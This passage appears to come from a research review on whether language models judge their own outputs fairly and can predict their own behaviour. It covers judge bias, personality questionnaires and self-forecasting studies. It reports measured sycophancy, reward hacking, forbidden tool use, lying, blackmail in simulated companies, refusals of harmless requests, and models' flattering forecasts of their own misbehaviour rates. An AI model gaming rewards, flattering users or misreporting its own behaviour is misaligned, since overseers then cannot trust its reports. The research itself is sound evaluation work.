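| Judge | Truthfulness | Jailbreaks | Toxicity | Grammar | Tendency to agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 15.5% | 5.5% | 3.2% | 7.4% | +2.4 |
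| Qwen 2.5 72B | 9.3% | 11.0% | 4.8% | 2.9% | +2.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 84.7% | 63.0% | 44.9% | 45.4% | −18.2 |
| GPT-5 | 5.6% | 10.7% | 2.1% | 4.7% | −1.4 |

All four Llama models leaned towards yes and all four OpenAI models towards no, while the Qwen models were mixed. Most of these leanings were small. If *a* is the share of items on which a judge says yes to both questions and *d* the share on which it says no to both, the last column equals (*a* − *d*)/2. GPT-5 therefore said no to both on about 3.7% of items and yes to both on about 1.0%, while Llama 3.3 70B said yes to both on about 6.6% and no to both on about 1.8%. An unreliable judge can still score near zero. Llama 3.2 1B contradicted itself on 66% of items on average but scored +0.2, because its errors in the two directions nearly cancelled out.

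Randomness explains little of the inconsistency between opposite wordings of a question. When Hwang and colleagues repeated identical prompts, GPT-5-mini's verdicts disagreed on 0.8% of items, compared with 5.7% when they reversed the wording. The written reasons could be as inconsistent as the verdicts. In one jailbreak case, GPT-5 agreed that a reply gave concrete guidance, citing its detailed design elements, but also agreed that the same reply avoided concrete guidance, calling it only a generic description.

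Some of the contradictions may come from the questions. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that negative yes/no questions such as "Don't you agree?" are ambiguous, because "yes" can mean agreement or disagreement. The truthfulness task asked whether an answer was "not truthful", which is slightly ambiguous in the same way. Judges contradicted themselves less often on the toxicity and grammar tasks, which used "non-toxic" and "incorrect" instead. The two jailbreak questions also aren't exact opposites, because a reply can give some guidance and avoid giving more.

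These judges were assessing texts by others, so the study did not measure leniency towards their own work. The wording problem still applies to self-assessment, because many self-assessments are also yes/no questions. P(True), for instance, normally involves asking the model only whether an answer is true, so a bias towards yes or no will make the figures too high or too low. The size of the effect may differ for a model's own answers, but nobody has tested both wordings in both conversation roles.

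### Blind grading

The simplest remedy for an authorship effect is to delete statements about who wrote a text and move the text from the assistant's turn into a new conversation. This should prevent the label effect that Chae and colleagues measured and much of the shift that Khullar and colleagues found. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) cites a similar benefit in debates between models. When Choi and colleagues removed the markers that identified each speaker, the gap between conforming to others and sticking to its own view fell from 0.608 to 0.024 for one model.

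Song tested whether a new conversation also helps a model find errors. Claude Opus 4.6 produced 30 pieces of code, documentation and presentation scripts, and five errors were then planted in each. Reviews were scored by F1, which combines the share of errors found with the share of reported errors that were real. A review in a new conversation scored 28.6% and one in the original conversation scored 27.1%, a difference well within chance. A second review in the original conversation scored 21.7%, significantly worse than the review in a new conversation. An earlier version of the paper had also reported that a new conversation did better than a single review in the original one, but that result came from one of three runs, and Song withdrew the claim after finding unreliable records.

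The planted errors may have made the test too easy on the original conversation, because the model hadn't made those mistakes and Khullar and colleagues found little leniency towards other authors' work. Errors that the model makes itself are a further difficulty, because hiding the author doesn't give it knowledge it lacked when it wrote the text. When Tsui moved models' natural errors into the user's message, the models caught only 4% to 11% of them.

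Blind grading also leaves the text itself unchanged, so a judge can still favour familiar phrasing or a conclusion it shares. Moving a text into the user's message doesn't make the judgement neutral either, since the model may take the text for the user's own work and respond more politely. Khullar and colleagues varied the baseline wording, for example by saying that another model had written the patch, and ratings changed little. This is reassuring for code, but the wording may matter more when the text is a poem.

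### Paired opposite wordings

To correct for a leaning towards yes or no, a developer can ask both questions and combine the answers. Let *y*₁ be the probability of "yes" when the question is whether an answer is correct, and *y*₂ the probability of "yes" when it is whether the answer is wrong. The combined estimate is

*p* = (*y*₁ + 1 − *y*₂) / 2.

If a model says yes to the first question with probability 0.8 and to the second with probability 0.4, the estimate is 0.7. A bias that adds the same amount *t* to both probabilities cancels out, and here *t* is 0.1. If the model gives only yes/no verdicts, a contradictory pair can flag the case for human review.

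The cancellation fails if the leaning differs between the two questions, for instance because the word "wrong" prompts the model to search for errors it would otherwise have missed. The average then mixes a careless judgement with a careful one, and the careful one alone might be better. Ambiguous negatives cause a similar problem, so "incorrect" is safer than "not correct". The pair also cannot reveal a confident mistake, since the model will call its answer correct and deny that it is wrong.

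## Self-description questionnaires compared with observed behaviour

Questionnaires ask a model to describe its behaviour in general, whereas the judgements covered so far concern a particular answer or text. Researchers have mostly used questionnaires about the *Big Five* human personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Models return steady profiles that differ from one model to the next. But model outputs are sensitive to phrasing and distribution shift, so a disposition that a model claims in a questionnaire may not carry over to open-ended conversation, as Google Research's *Evaluating alignment of behavioral dispositions in LLMs* points out.

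### Trait scores, reliability and validity

The usual answer scale runs from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Some statements describe the opposite of the trait, so researchers reverse those answers by subtracting them from 6, then average all the answers to get the trait score. If a model gives 4 to "I add background nobody asked for" and 2 to "I stop once I have answered", its wordiness score is (4 + (6 − 2)) / 2 = 4.

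*Reliability* is consistency. A model's score should be similar when it takes the questionnaire again, and the statements for one trait should rank the models in much the same way. The usual measure of the second kind is Cronbach's alpha:

α = (*k* / (*k* − 1)) × (1 − Σ Var(itemᵢ) / Var(total))

Here *k* is the number of statements and the total is the sum of a model's answers. If three models answer 2, 3 and 4 respectively to each of two statements, α is 1. If the first two models swap their answers to the second statement, α falls to 0.67.

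A questionnaire score is *valid* if it corresponds to the behaviour it names. A reliable score isn't necessarily valid, since a model trained to call itself cautious may do so every time, regardless of how it responds to risky requests. In *Stable Personas* (2026), the self-ratings of models with strongly worded personas rose by an average of only 0.20 points between turns 6 and 18 of a conversation, while observers' ratings of the same personas fell by 2.7 to 4.0 points, depending on the prompt format.

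A model that agrees with whatever it reads can also produce a high α, because its answers to all the statements will be high together. Reversed statements should expose this, and *ActTraitBench* (2026) warns that models often agree with conflicting statements, which can make α misleading.

### Order, wording and self-presentation

Questionnaire changes that a person would barely notice can shift a model's answers substantially. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), reversing the order of the answer options shifted one small model's average answers by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 0.8 points on a five-point scale.

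*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) summarises several other effects. Gupta and colleagues got nearly opposite profiles from the same model by paraphrasing the prompt. Dorner and colleagues found agreement bias of up to 1.5 points. Salecha and colleagues found that answers shifted towards the socially desirable end by up to 1.2 standard deviations as a model answered more questions, and that the shift was larger in more capable models.

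The bias doesn't always favour agreement, as the yes/no judging tasks showed. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* found that models leaned towards answering "no" in English.

### A questionnaire about habits of language models

Psychologists wrote the Big Five questionnaires for people, so if a model's scores fail to predict its behaviour, human traits may be the wrong categories for it. To rule out that explanation, Contreras wrote 300 new items about habits that researchers have documented in language models, such as refusing harmless requests, agreeing with users to please them and adding disclaimers. The items were 240 statements to agree or disagree with and 60 scenarios with four possible responses each.

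The 25 models came from 17 developers and included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model answered every item 30 times, always in a new conversation, so earlier questions could not influence later answers.

Contreras then used *factor analysis*, which finds groups of statements whose answers rise and fall together. It produced five groups, or factors, and kept 100 of the 240 statements. The congruence in the last column measures how similar the factors from runs 1–15 are to those from runs 16–30. Researchers usually treat factors as equivalent when their congruence is 0.95 or more.

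| Factor | Meaning of a high score | Statements | α | Congruence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | Adapts to the user, structures answers, engages | 29 | 0.972 | 0.976 |
| Deference | Stays within the request, withholds its own judgement | 26 | 0.974 | 0.973 |
| Guardedness | Cautious, refuses ambiguous requests | 16 | 0.936 | 0.968 |
| Boldness | Original, confident, opinionated | 10 | 0.930 | 0.957 |
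| Verbosity | Adds disclaimers, preambles and offers of help | 19 | 0.940 | 0.961 |

This questionnaire is very reliable by the usual standards. But both sets of runs come from the same 25 models, so the congruence shows that these models answer consistently, and other models might not produce the same five factors. When Contreras left out OpenAI's four models, the congruence for verbosity fell to 0.611.

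The scoring key also doesn't control for a model's general tendency to agree, which shifts the score on every factor. Agreeing with any statement always raises the score for guardedness, boldness or verbosity, and always lowers it for responsiveness or deference. A high α can't reveal this problem, and Contreras accepts that agreement bias may have inflated the internal consistency. Some statements also fit their factor's name poorly. For example, a model gains points for guardedness by agreeing that it leaves out qualifications that add nothing.

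### Scores compared with behaviour

Contreras observed the models' behaviour using 20 casual requests, four for each factor. One asked for the difference between a crocodile and an alligator, another for a kickball team name for an accounting department, and a third for a scene in a thriller where the hero gets a fake driving licence. Each model answered each request five times, which gave 2,500 replies.

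A group of 151 people rated 300 of these replies online against five statements, including one about whether the AI held back from fully engaging with the request. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 rated the full set of replies against the same statements, except that none of them rated replies from its own developer's models. Contreras averaged the ratings each model received and compared them with that model's questionnaire scores.

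The human ratings are noisy, which limits how strongly anything can correlate with them. If *r*ₓₓ is the reliability of the questionnaire scores and *r*ᵧᵧ that of the human ratings, the highest correlation to expect is

*r*ₘₐₓ = √(*r*ₓₓ × *r*ᵧᵧ).

Contreras estimated *r*ᵧᵧ by repeatedly splitting each model's ratings into random halves and comparing the halves. For verbosity, the two reliabilities are 0.994 and 0.31, so the ceiling on the correlation is about 0.56. The table gives the correlations across the 25 models.

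| Factor | Self-report and humans | Ceiling | Self-report and model judges | Humans and model judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.55 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | 0.78 | −0.11 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | 0.70 | −0.11 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| Mean | 0.09 | | 0.13 | 0.51 |

People and model judges agreed moderately well about how the models behave, with a mean correlation of 0.51. The models' descriptions of themselves correlated with the human ratings at only 0.09 on average (95% confidence interval −0.07 to 0.18). Even the top of that interval is far below the ceilings set by noise in the ratings, so noise can't explain the low correlation.

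The average correlation is estimated much more precisely than the correlation for any single factor. With 25 models, the interval for one factor typically extends about 0.4 on either side of the estimate, so a moderate correlation for boldness or responsiveness remains possible.

Guardedness looks like the clearest failure of self-description, because its human ratings are the most reliable. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as 1.98 standard deviations less guarded than average, while people rated it slightly more guarded than average. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than average, while people rated it 1.92 standard deviations more guarded. But most of the 20 requests gave a model little reason for caution. On the four that did, the correlation between self-descriptions and human ratings was +0.35, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.62. This is weak evidence because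 it rests on six to nine ratings per model, but it is consistent with models having some self-knowledge about how cautious they are when caution matters.

Verbosity is the partial exception, with a correlation of 0.40, or 71% of the ceiling. The interval includes zero, and confirming a correlation of that size would take about 50 models. But when Contreras looked at each request separately, the correlation was positive for 13 of the 20, and the average was reliably above zero. Self-reported verbosity hardly predicted how many words a model wrote (*r* = 0.12) but predicted offers of further help somewhat better (*r* = 0.35). The models may have a rough idea of how much they add unasked without knowing how long their answers are.

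### Statements and scenarios

Contreras wrote direct statements and scenarios about the same 12 candidate habits. For verbosity, the direct statement is about whether the model tends to give more background than the user wanted. The scenario describes a request and offers four replies with increasing amounts of extra material. If both formats measure one underlying habit, models that score high on one should score high on the other. The mean correlation was −0.067, so the models' rankings on the two formats were unrelated.

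A score can be almost perfectly repeatable within one format and still be no help in predicting the score in another. This is a serious problem for anyone who treats either score as a measure of the model's character.

Scenarios differ from statements in more than format, though, because a scenario supplies a situation that a statement leaves open. There were only five scenarios per habit, so their scores may be noisier. Contreras didn't run a controlled test of paraphrases or compare the scenario answers with the 2,500 replies, so it is unclear whether scenarios predict behaviour better than statements do.

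### Closer agreement with model judges than with people

The models' self-descriptions of their responsiveness correlated 0.53 with model judges' ratings but only 0.18 with people's ratings. A developer who checked the questionnaire only against model judges would conclude that it worked quite well.

Length, Markdown formatting and exclamation marks don't explain why the questionnaire agrees with the judges. When Contreras controlled for these features, the correlation with the judges rose to 0.67, while the correlation with people was still only 0.30. Simple self-preference can't be the reason either, because the judges never rated their own developer's models. Contreras suggests that training may have given models a shared concept of how a helpful assistant sounds, which affects both their self-descriptions and their ratings of others.

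Noise accounts for part of the difference, because the people rated far fewer replies. If the true correlation were 0.53 for both groups, the unreliability of the human ratings alone would reduce it to about 0.36 (0.53 × √0.47). The observed correlation was 0.18, but 25 models are too few to draw firm conclusions from the remaining gap.

The formal tests are similarly inconclusive. The difference between 0.53 and 0.18 has a *p*-value of 0.042, which would not be significant after correcting for the five factors tested. Contreras also asked whether a single shared quality could underlie all three sets of scores. If that quality has non-negative correlations of *a* with self-reports, *b* with human ratings and *c* with judges' ratings, then the correlation between self-reports and human ratings is *ab*. This can't be smaller than the product of the other two correlations, (*ac*)(*bc*), because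 *c*² is at most 1. The observed 0.18 is smaller than that product, which is about 0.3, but the confidence interval for the shortfall includes zero, so a single shared quality remains possible.

An earlier version of the analysis rejected that possibility, but it had averaged some statements in the wrong direction, and correcting the error weakened the result. Several of the 25 models also come from the same developers, so they provide less independent evidence than 25 unrelated models would.

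### Specific intentions instead of broad traits

*The Personality Illusion* found that Big Five scores don't reliably predict models' behaviour, and that assigning a persona changes a model's self-reports much more than its behaviour. Most of the same researchers later argued that such tests are too harsh. Even in people, the correlation between a broad trait and a specific act rarely exceeds 0.20. Earlier studies had also given the questionnaire and the task in separate conversations, so the model couldn't see its questionnaire answers when it did the task.

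Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, therefore used the Theory of Planned Behavior. This theory predicts an act from a person's intention to perform it, which depends on their attitude to the act, the social pressure they feel and how much control they think they have. The questions name the act and its setting, such as whether someone intends to turn cards over carefully in a particular card game, whereas a Big Five questionnaire might include a question about whether they are generally cautious. In people, intention and behaviour correlate at about 0.47.

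The researchers tested 11 models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on four tasks:

- In the card game, a model chose how many cards to turn over for a reward, at the risk of a penalty.
- In the sycophancy task, it answered a moral dilemma, saw someone else's conflicting opinion and answered again.
- In the honesty task, it gave its confidence in a factual answer and then reconsidered that confidence.
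- In the implicit bias task, it completed a text version of the association test that psychologists use to detect stereotypes.

For each task, the questions concerned one of two policies, such as avoiding losses or seeking gains in the card game. The behaviour score measured how well the model's choices fitted the policy. The researchers tested each model on both policies under 27 combinations of system instructions, random seed and *temperature*, which controls how randomly the model picks tokens. This gave about 54 pairs of self-report and behaviour scores for each model. They computed the correlation between the two scores within each model, then averaged it across models. The last column below instead shows how well a model's behaviour in one arrangement correlated with its behaviour in the other.

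| Task | Self-report used | Same conversation | Separate conversations | Consistency of the behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | Attitude | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Sycophancy | Intention | 0.47 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| Card game | Intention | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| Implicit bias | Intention | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.98 |

Excluding implicit bias, the average correlation within one conversation was 0.40, which is in the usual range for people. On the same three tasks, the highest correlations for Big Five traits were only 0.06 to 0.07. When the models had personas, their Big Five scales were about as reliable as people's, with average α values of 0.79 to 0.86, but still didn't predict behaviour, so unreliable answers were not the reason for the low correlations.

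### What separate conversations remove

The same-conversation figures are poor evidence that models know how they behave. A questionnaire about a policy can prompt a model to follow it, and the sycophancy results suggest that this happened. After answering questions about independent judgement, several models almost never gave way to the other opinion. When the questionnaire was in a separate conversation, the same models gave way 75% to 100% of the time. Their self-reports were fairly similar in both arrangements (*r* = 0.59).

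Only two of the 11 models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B, kept a clearly positive overall correlation in separate conversations. Qwen3-235B's correlation fell from 0.72 to −0.14. The average correlation for honesty was still 0.53, but mostly because of three models with correlations of 0.86 or more. Seven models had correlations of 0.15 or less.

Assigning a persona made self-reports more consistent between conversations in 75% of model-task combinations. It didn't restore the link between self-reports and behaviour in any model that had lost it, and for honesty the correlation dropped from 0.53 to 0.38.

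The result for implicit bias persisted across conversations, but stronger stated intentions to avoid bias went with *more* stereotyped associations, so a user who took the self-report at face value would be misled. Kocielnik and colleagues had expected this negative correlation and count it as consistent with the theory, because people who try hard to suppress a bias sometimes show the same pattern. However, when the researchers compared the two policies under matched settings, the correlation was weakly positive (0.16). The negative correlation may therefore depend more on which policy the questions named than on any knowledge the model has of its own biases.

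This reply to the earlier work is right that broad traits are a poor basis for predicting a particular act. It is a weaker answer to Contreras, who had already replaced human traits with habits of language models, though the statements were still about general tendencies. Contreras asked whether models that call themselves more cautious than others behave more cautiously, which matters to someone choosing between models, whereas Kocielnik and colleagues mainly asked whether one model's behaviour changes along with its self-report. With 11 models, they could make only rough comparisons between models. Models with higher neuroticism scores took fewer risks in the card game, as predicted, but those with higher openness scores showed more implicit bias, the opposite of the prediction.

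Giving the questionnaire and observing the behaviour in separate conversations may be a harsh test, but it reflects normal use. A company that gives a model a questionnaire before buying it won't paste the answers into every customer's chat.

### Behaviour that changes with the question

A model's self-description can also be inaccurate because its behaviour depends on how the prompt is worded. In a small 2026 experiment, researchers reworded seven prompts in 26 ways each, from adding typos to changing the tone, and gave the versions to 14 models. The prompts came from three alignment evaluations, which test for dishonesty, attempts at harmful persuasion and sycophancy.

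The results were noisy. Each version ran only four times, many scores were already near the top or bottom of the scale, and no type of rewording had a consistent effect across all three evaluations. On the sycophancy prompts, though, almost every model's score changed more when the wording changed than when the original prompt was repeated. Presenting a prompt as hypothetical consistently increased sycophancy, especially in less capable models, although a few older Llama models accounted for much of that difference.

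A model's self-report that it resists pressure from users may be accurate for direct questions and inaccurate for hypothetical ones. A questionnaire item that mentions neither type of question can't distinguish between them, whereas a forecast of the model's score on a named evaluation at least refers to prompts fixed in advance.

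## Whether models predict their own behaviour better than others can

Researchers can easily check a model's forecast of its own behaviour on a prompt by running the prompt in a new conversation. To find out whether the model has an advantage in predicting itself, they also need to compare its forecast with that of another forecaster who has the same information.

### Two models trained on one model's record

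Binder, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Looking Inward*, fine-tuned models to predict properties of their own responses. For example, a model asked to continue the list "Laos, Peru, Fiji" might answer "Togo". In a separate conversation, the researchers asked the model what the second character of its response would be if it were given the same list (here, "o"). Other questions asked whether a number in its response would be even, or whether it would choose the more wealth-seeking of two options. The model had to answer without writing out any reasoning. Training used 30,000 examples from six datasets, and the main tests used six other datasets.

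Before this training, the models did about as well as someone who always guessed their most common answer. Training raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 32.6% to 49.4%, and Llama 3.1 70B reached 48.5%.

The researchers then trained GPT-4o on the same number and mix of examples of Llama's behaviour. Although GPT-4o was more capable, it predicted Llama's responses with only 31.8% accuracy, compared with Llama's 48.5%. In the reverse test, Llama predicted GPT-4o's responses with 36.6% accuracy, compared with GPT-4o's 49.4%. Because each model predicted itself better than the other model did, general ability can't explain the advantage. More data didn't close the gap, since GPT-4o's accuracy on Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples. If the models relied only on the training examples, neither should consistently predict itself better. Binder and colleagues therefore concluded that the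 models had privileged access to their own behaviour. GPT-3.5's advantage was only 0.8 points.

Llama also learned to predict how likely it was to give each answer, although the training examples contained only each model's most likely answer. On a held-out task about lists of animals, the average deviation between its predicted and actual probabilities fell from 23.0 to 8.7 points. Training Llama on another model's answers reduced the deviation only to 21.3.

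The researchers also tested directly whether a model's self-predictions track changes in its behaviour. After GPT-4o had learned to predict its own behaviour, they changed that behaviour by fine-tuning it on 1,000 responses from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which included no hypothetical questions. On prompts where GPT-4o's answer had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time.

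However, the ability was narrow. The models couldn't predict properties of longer outputs, such as the name of the main character in a story they would write. They also couldn't predict whether an opinion in the prompt would bias their answer. Training didn't consistently improve their results on tests less similar to the training questions, including one where copies of a model had to coordinate.

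### Whether the hypothetical question is only a rephrasing

Sceptics offer a simpler explanation of the main result. Training may have taught the models to ignore the words "if you were asked" and answer the rest, so that the question becomes "What is the second letter of the next country in this list?" A model would then predict its own behaviour better than its rival does simply because it answers two versions of one question the same way.

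The researchers reply that the two answers differ. The original response is "Togo" and the correct forecast is "o", so the model has to work out a property of a response it hasn't written. They add that untrained models do badly on the hypothetical questions, which would be odd if the questions were obvious rephrasings. Sceptics answer that the training teaches the shortcut.

The two sides largely agree about the process. Binder and colleagues suggest that the model simulates its response internally and then extracts the property it was asked to predict, and they count this as introspection. Stricter definitions would exclude this process because they also require a computation about it. The process could work for a one-word answer and fail for a story, because the model can't compute a whole story before it writes the first word of its forecast. It also gives the model no general knowledge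 of its habits.

Another weakness is that the researchers asked both models about "your" response, even when the correct answer was another model's. They accept that this wording may have handicapped the rival, but had not tested whether it did.

### Forecasts of how often a model does something

People who deploy a model usually want to know about its habits, such as how often it gives in to a user who is wrong. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested forecasts of this kind with nine evaluations. These covered:

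- demographic bias in decisions about loans, jobs and parole
- accuracy on exam questions
- sycophancy, measured as abandoning a correct answer when the user disagrees
- reward hacking, here choosing an option the model believes is wrong because it earns more points
- use of forbidden tools under pressure
- violations of an airline's policy by a customer-service agent
- how often that agent hands the customer to a human
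- lying under pressure
- blackmail, leaks and letting someone die in simulated companies

Each evaluation has several *conditions*, such as the subjects of an exam, and a measured rate for each. Fifteen methods predicted how the rates would vary across conditions. Each method's score is the correlation between its predicted rates and the measured rates, averaged over models and evaluations. The 12 model entries were six small and mid-size models plus Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, with the last three each entered twice, with and without reasoning.

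As with the human ratings in the questionnaire study, noise in the measured rates limits the correlation that even a perfect forecaster could reach. Blandfort and Pawar estimated this limit, the *noise ceiling*, and excluded cases where noise outweighed real variation. They chose each method's settings on one part of the data and wrote down the results they expected. Then, without further changes, they scored the remaining part, the test set, once.

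| Information given to the forecaster | Subject of the question | Mean correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the situation | The model itself | 0.04 |
| Description of the situation | AI agents in general | 0.16 |
| The model's measured rates under other conditions | The model itself | 0.19 |
| The same rates, given to Claude Sonnet 4 | The model being tested | 0.28 |
| The exact test questions | The model itself | 0.24 |
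| The exact test questions | AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| The exact test questions, given to the other models | Each of those models itself | 0.35 |
| The other models' measured behaviour | No question asked | 0.53 |

Models' predictions of their own rates were almost useless when they saw only a description of the situation. Seeing the exact questions helped, but the typical correlation was still only 27% of the noise ceiling. In the sixth row's control, a *generic-subject question*, the model sees the same test questions but predicts what "capable AI agents in general" would do. This did at least as well as asking the model about itself, and the difference of 0.03 was well within the margin of error.

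The 0.35 in the seventh row overstates how well other models predict a model's behaviour, because it comes from averaging several models' answers, which cancels some of their individual errors. A fairer comparison scores each model's answers separately against every model's behaviour. The answers correlated 0.27 with the behaviour of the model that gave them and 0.25 with that of other models. This difference is negligible, and the advantage was similarly small for the generic-subject question.

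The 0.53 in the last row isn't a fair target for a self-report either, because it comes from measurements, not forecasts. It shows how similar a model's pattern of behaviour is to that of other models. After Blandfort and Pawar controlled for this shared pattern, answers based on the exact questions still had a correlation of 0.12 with behaviour (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.20). This could reflect a little self-knowledge, but it could also arise if a model reads the questions more carefully than its peers do on average.

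When six of the models read some of a model's measured rates and predicted the rest, they did about as well on their own records (a score of 0.24) as on other models' (0.25).

### One model's sycophancy

In the sycophancy evaluation, Llama-3.3-70B answers multiple-choice questions from an exam subject, and after each answer the user insists that a different option is correct. The rate for a subject is how often the model abandons a correct answer.

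Blandfort and Pawar asked Llama how many times out of 100 it would change its answer, and it predicted zero for every subject. Correlation is undefined for a constant forecast, so this one was scored as zero. For the one subject they present in detail, Llama also predicted zero when they asked about a capable AI assistant. They then showed Llama each exam question with the user's objection, had it estimate the chance that it would give in, and averaged the estimates by subject. These averages had a correlation of 0.20 with Llama's real behaviour. The average behaviour of the other models, which can be measured without asking Llama anything, had a correlation of 0.37.

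Most models, including Llama, evidently give in more easily on the same subjects. When Llama could see the questions, its predictions captured some of this pattern, but less than measurements of other models did.

### Where there was something to know

A failure to find self-knowledge means little if models all behave alike. Blandfort and Pawar therefore estimated how much of the reliable variation in a model's behaviour was specific to it:

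self-specific share = 1 − (*r* / *c*)²

Here *r* is the correlation between the model's rates and the other models' average rates, and *c* is the noise ceiling. If *r* is 0.6 and *c* is 0.9, the share is about 0.56.

The share was only about 0.04 for exam accuracy, because models find the same subjects hard, and about 0.10 for reward hacking. A model could hardly have shown special knowledge of itself on either, so those two null results are nearly uninformative. For violations of airline policy, the share was about 0.97. There, models given the exact questions scored 0.11 when asked about themselves and −0.09 when asked about AI agents in general. But these figures come from seven conditions, and the models saw only the start of a long conversation with a customer, so they may have failed because they couldn't foresee the rest.

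The evaluation of demographic bias is the most promising place in the study to look for self-knowledge. Its share was 0.76, and the questions contained everything that the model would see when it made the decision. Self-prediction and the generic-subject question both scored 0.26. However, five of the 12 entries were excluded because of noise, and self-prediction added only a little (0.15) to what other models' behaviour already predicted.

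On the data used to choose the settings, models seemed to have a larger advantage in predicting their own behaviour, at 0.21 for forbidden tools and 0.17 for exam accuracy. This advantage disappeared on the test set, where the figures were −0.11 and 0.03. Of the 13 expectations that Blandfort and Pawar had written down, nine held, one held in part and three failed.

### First-person wording and flattering answers

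The self-reports were, however, more favourable than the generic answers. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models given only a description put their own rate 15 points lower than that of AI agents in general. When they saw the exact questions, the gap was 9 points. They put themselves higher on exam accuracy, where a high rate is good. This analysis was not planned in advance, but general caution about giving high numbers would not easily explain the pattern.

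A "flattering" answer here is one that is more favourable than the generic answer, and it can still be accurate. For reward hacking, models given a description gave answers about themselves that were only 2 points too low, but their answers about AI agents in general were 31 points too high. Across all nine evaluations, however, the generic answers were closer to the true level on average, with an error of −7 points compared with −19 for the models' answers about themselves.

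Blandfort and Pawar ran a follow-up with six models to find out which part of the wording mattered. They separately varied whether the final question referred to "you" or to an AI assistant, and whether the description before it used the second or third person. When the models were given the exact test questions, all versions produced correlations between 0.32 and 0.38, with no reliable differences. When they were given only a description in the second person, changing "you" to an AI assistant raised the correlation from 0.11 to 0.19. With a third-person description, the two versions produced correlations of 0.07 and 0.06.

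These answers do poorly on invariance, although their average accuracy hardly changed when the question was about an AI assistant instead of "you". When models had only a second-person description, 72% of their answers about themselves were exactly zero, compared with 49% of their answers about an AI assistant. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that models respond to "would you" by stating a policy, such as "I would not", but respond to a question about assistants by estimating a frequency. The two versions also produced different rankings of the conditions. A developer can therefore replace one question with the other with little effect on average accuracy, but can't treat the answer about assistants as a self-report with the bias removed.

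Llama 4 Maverick predicted that it would not use forbidden tools when the prompt was formal, plain or informal. When the prompt combined slang with a remark that models do this all the time, the model stopped giving that answer, and its predictions had a correlation of about 0.47 with its behaviour. The same prompt didn't improve the predictions of any other model tested. More explicit wording could make a model less likely to predict its own misbehaviour. When the prompt explained exactly how the reward-hacking test worked, one Gemini model's average forecast of its own reward-hacking rate fell from 75% to zero.

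### Larger models

The three larger models were at the frontier when Blandfort and Pawar ran the study in mid-2026. On the four evaluations that allowed a comparison, their self-reports scored 0.02 higher than those of the smaller models (confidence interval −0.12 to 0.17). When shown the exact questions, the larger models scored 0.36 and the smaller models 0.32. Removing "you" from the question that asked for a forecast did not lower the larger models' scores, and their forecasts matched the smaller models' behaviour about as well as their own.

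No gain was detected, but the interval includes a sizeable improvement, so a gain can't be ruled out. Across the 12 entries, models with higher exam scores tended to give more accurate self-reports (*r* = 0.48), but with so few entries this could be due to chance. Some of the larger models never misbehaved in certain evaluations, so there was no misbehaviour to predict.

### Training on one's own record

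Blandfort and Pawar also tried to teach self-knowledge by fine-tuning four models on their own measured behaviour. The models had to predict their acquiescence, measured as how much more often they would endorse a behaviour when endorsing it meant answering "yes" than when it meant answering "no". Every model's forecasts improved greatly on kinds of question left out of training.

But fine-tuning also changed the models' behaviour. After training, Qwen2.5-72B's forecasts had a correlation of 0.95 with its old behaviour and 0.85 with its new behaviour, so a developer who checked them only against the old behaviour would overestimate its self-knowledge. Llama-3.3-70B's behaviour changed most, but its forecasts had a higher correlation with its new behaviour (0.93) than with its old behaviour (0.74). Blandfort and Pawar nevertheless describe it as partly reporting its old behaviour.

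Training can also make a model easier for anyone to predict. After fine-tuning, the correlation between Llama's self-reports and its behaviour on the demographic-bias evaluation rose by 0.22. But the correlation between other models' average behaviour and Llama's rose by 0.13, because fine-tuning had made Llama more typical. The remaining 0.09 reflects a gain in knowledge specific to Llama. The gains didn't spread reliably to other evaluations.

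Blandfort and Pawar also trained models in a way similar to Binder and colleagues, using 30,000 questions about properties of a single response. Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy on held-out questions of that type rose from 45.8% to 73.6%, but its forecasts of its own rates barely improved, with the correlation rising from 0.18 to 0.19. The same happened in three other model families.

So the two papers don't contradict each other. Predicting its response to a particular prompt and knowing how often it does something are separate abilities for a model, and only the first improved. Blandfort and Pawar hypothesise that when a model reads a prompt, its activations already contain information about its response, so training only has to connect that information to the model's self-report. But no single prompt makes the network compute a rate over many situations, so they suggest that training can only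 teach the model to associate certain kinds of question with certain numbers. One way to test this would be to probe the activations for such rates.

### Predicting refusals

Models seem much better at predicting when they will refuse a request. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (Gondil, 2026) tested four models on 300 requests covering ten sensitive topics at five levels of harm, from plainly educational to plainly harmful, with two paraphrases of each. The most harmful requests came from AdvBench, an existing set of harmful requests. Each model first predicted whether it would refuse, then received the same request in a new conversation.

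Accuracy alone can hide a leaning towards one answer, so Gondil used *signal detection theory*, which separates two quantities. The hit rate *H* is the share of refused requests that the model predicted it would refuse, and the false-alarm rate *F* is the share of answered requests for which it wrongly predicted a refusal. With *z* as the function that converts a proportion to a position on the standard normal curve,

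*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

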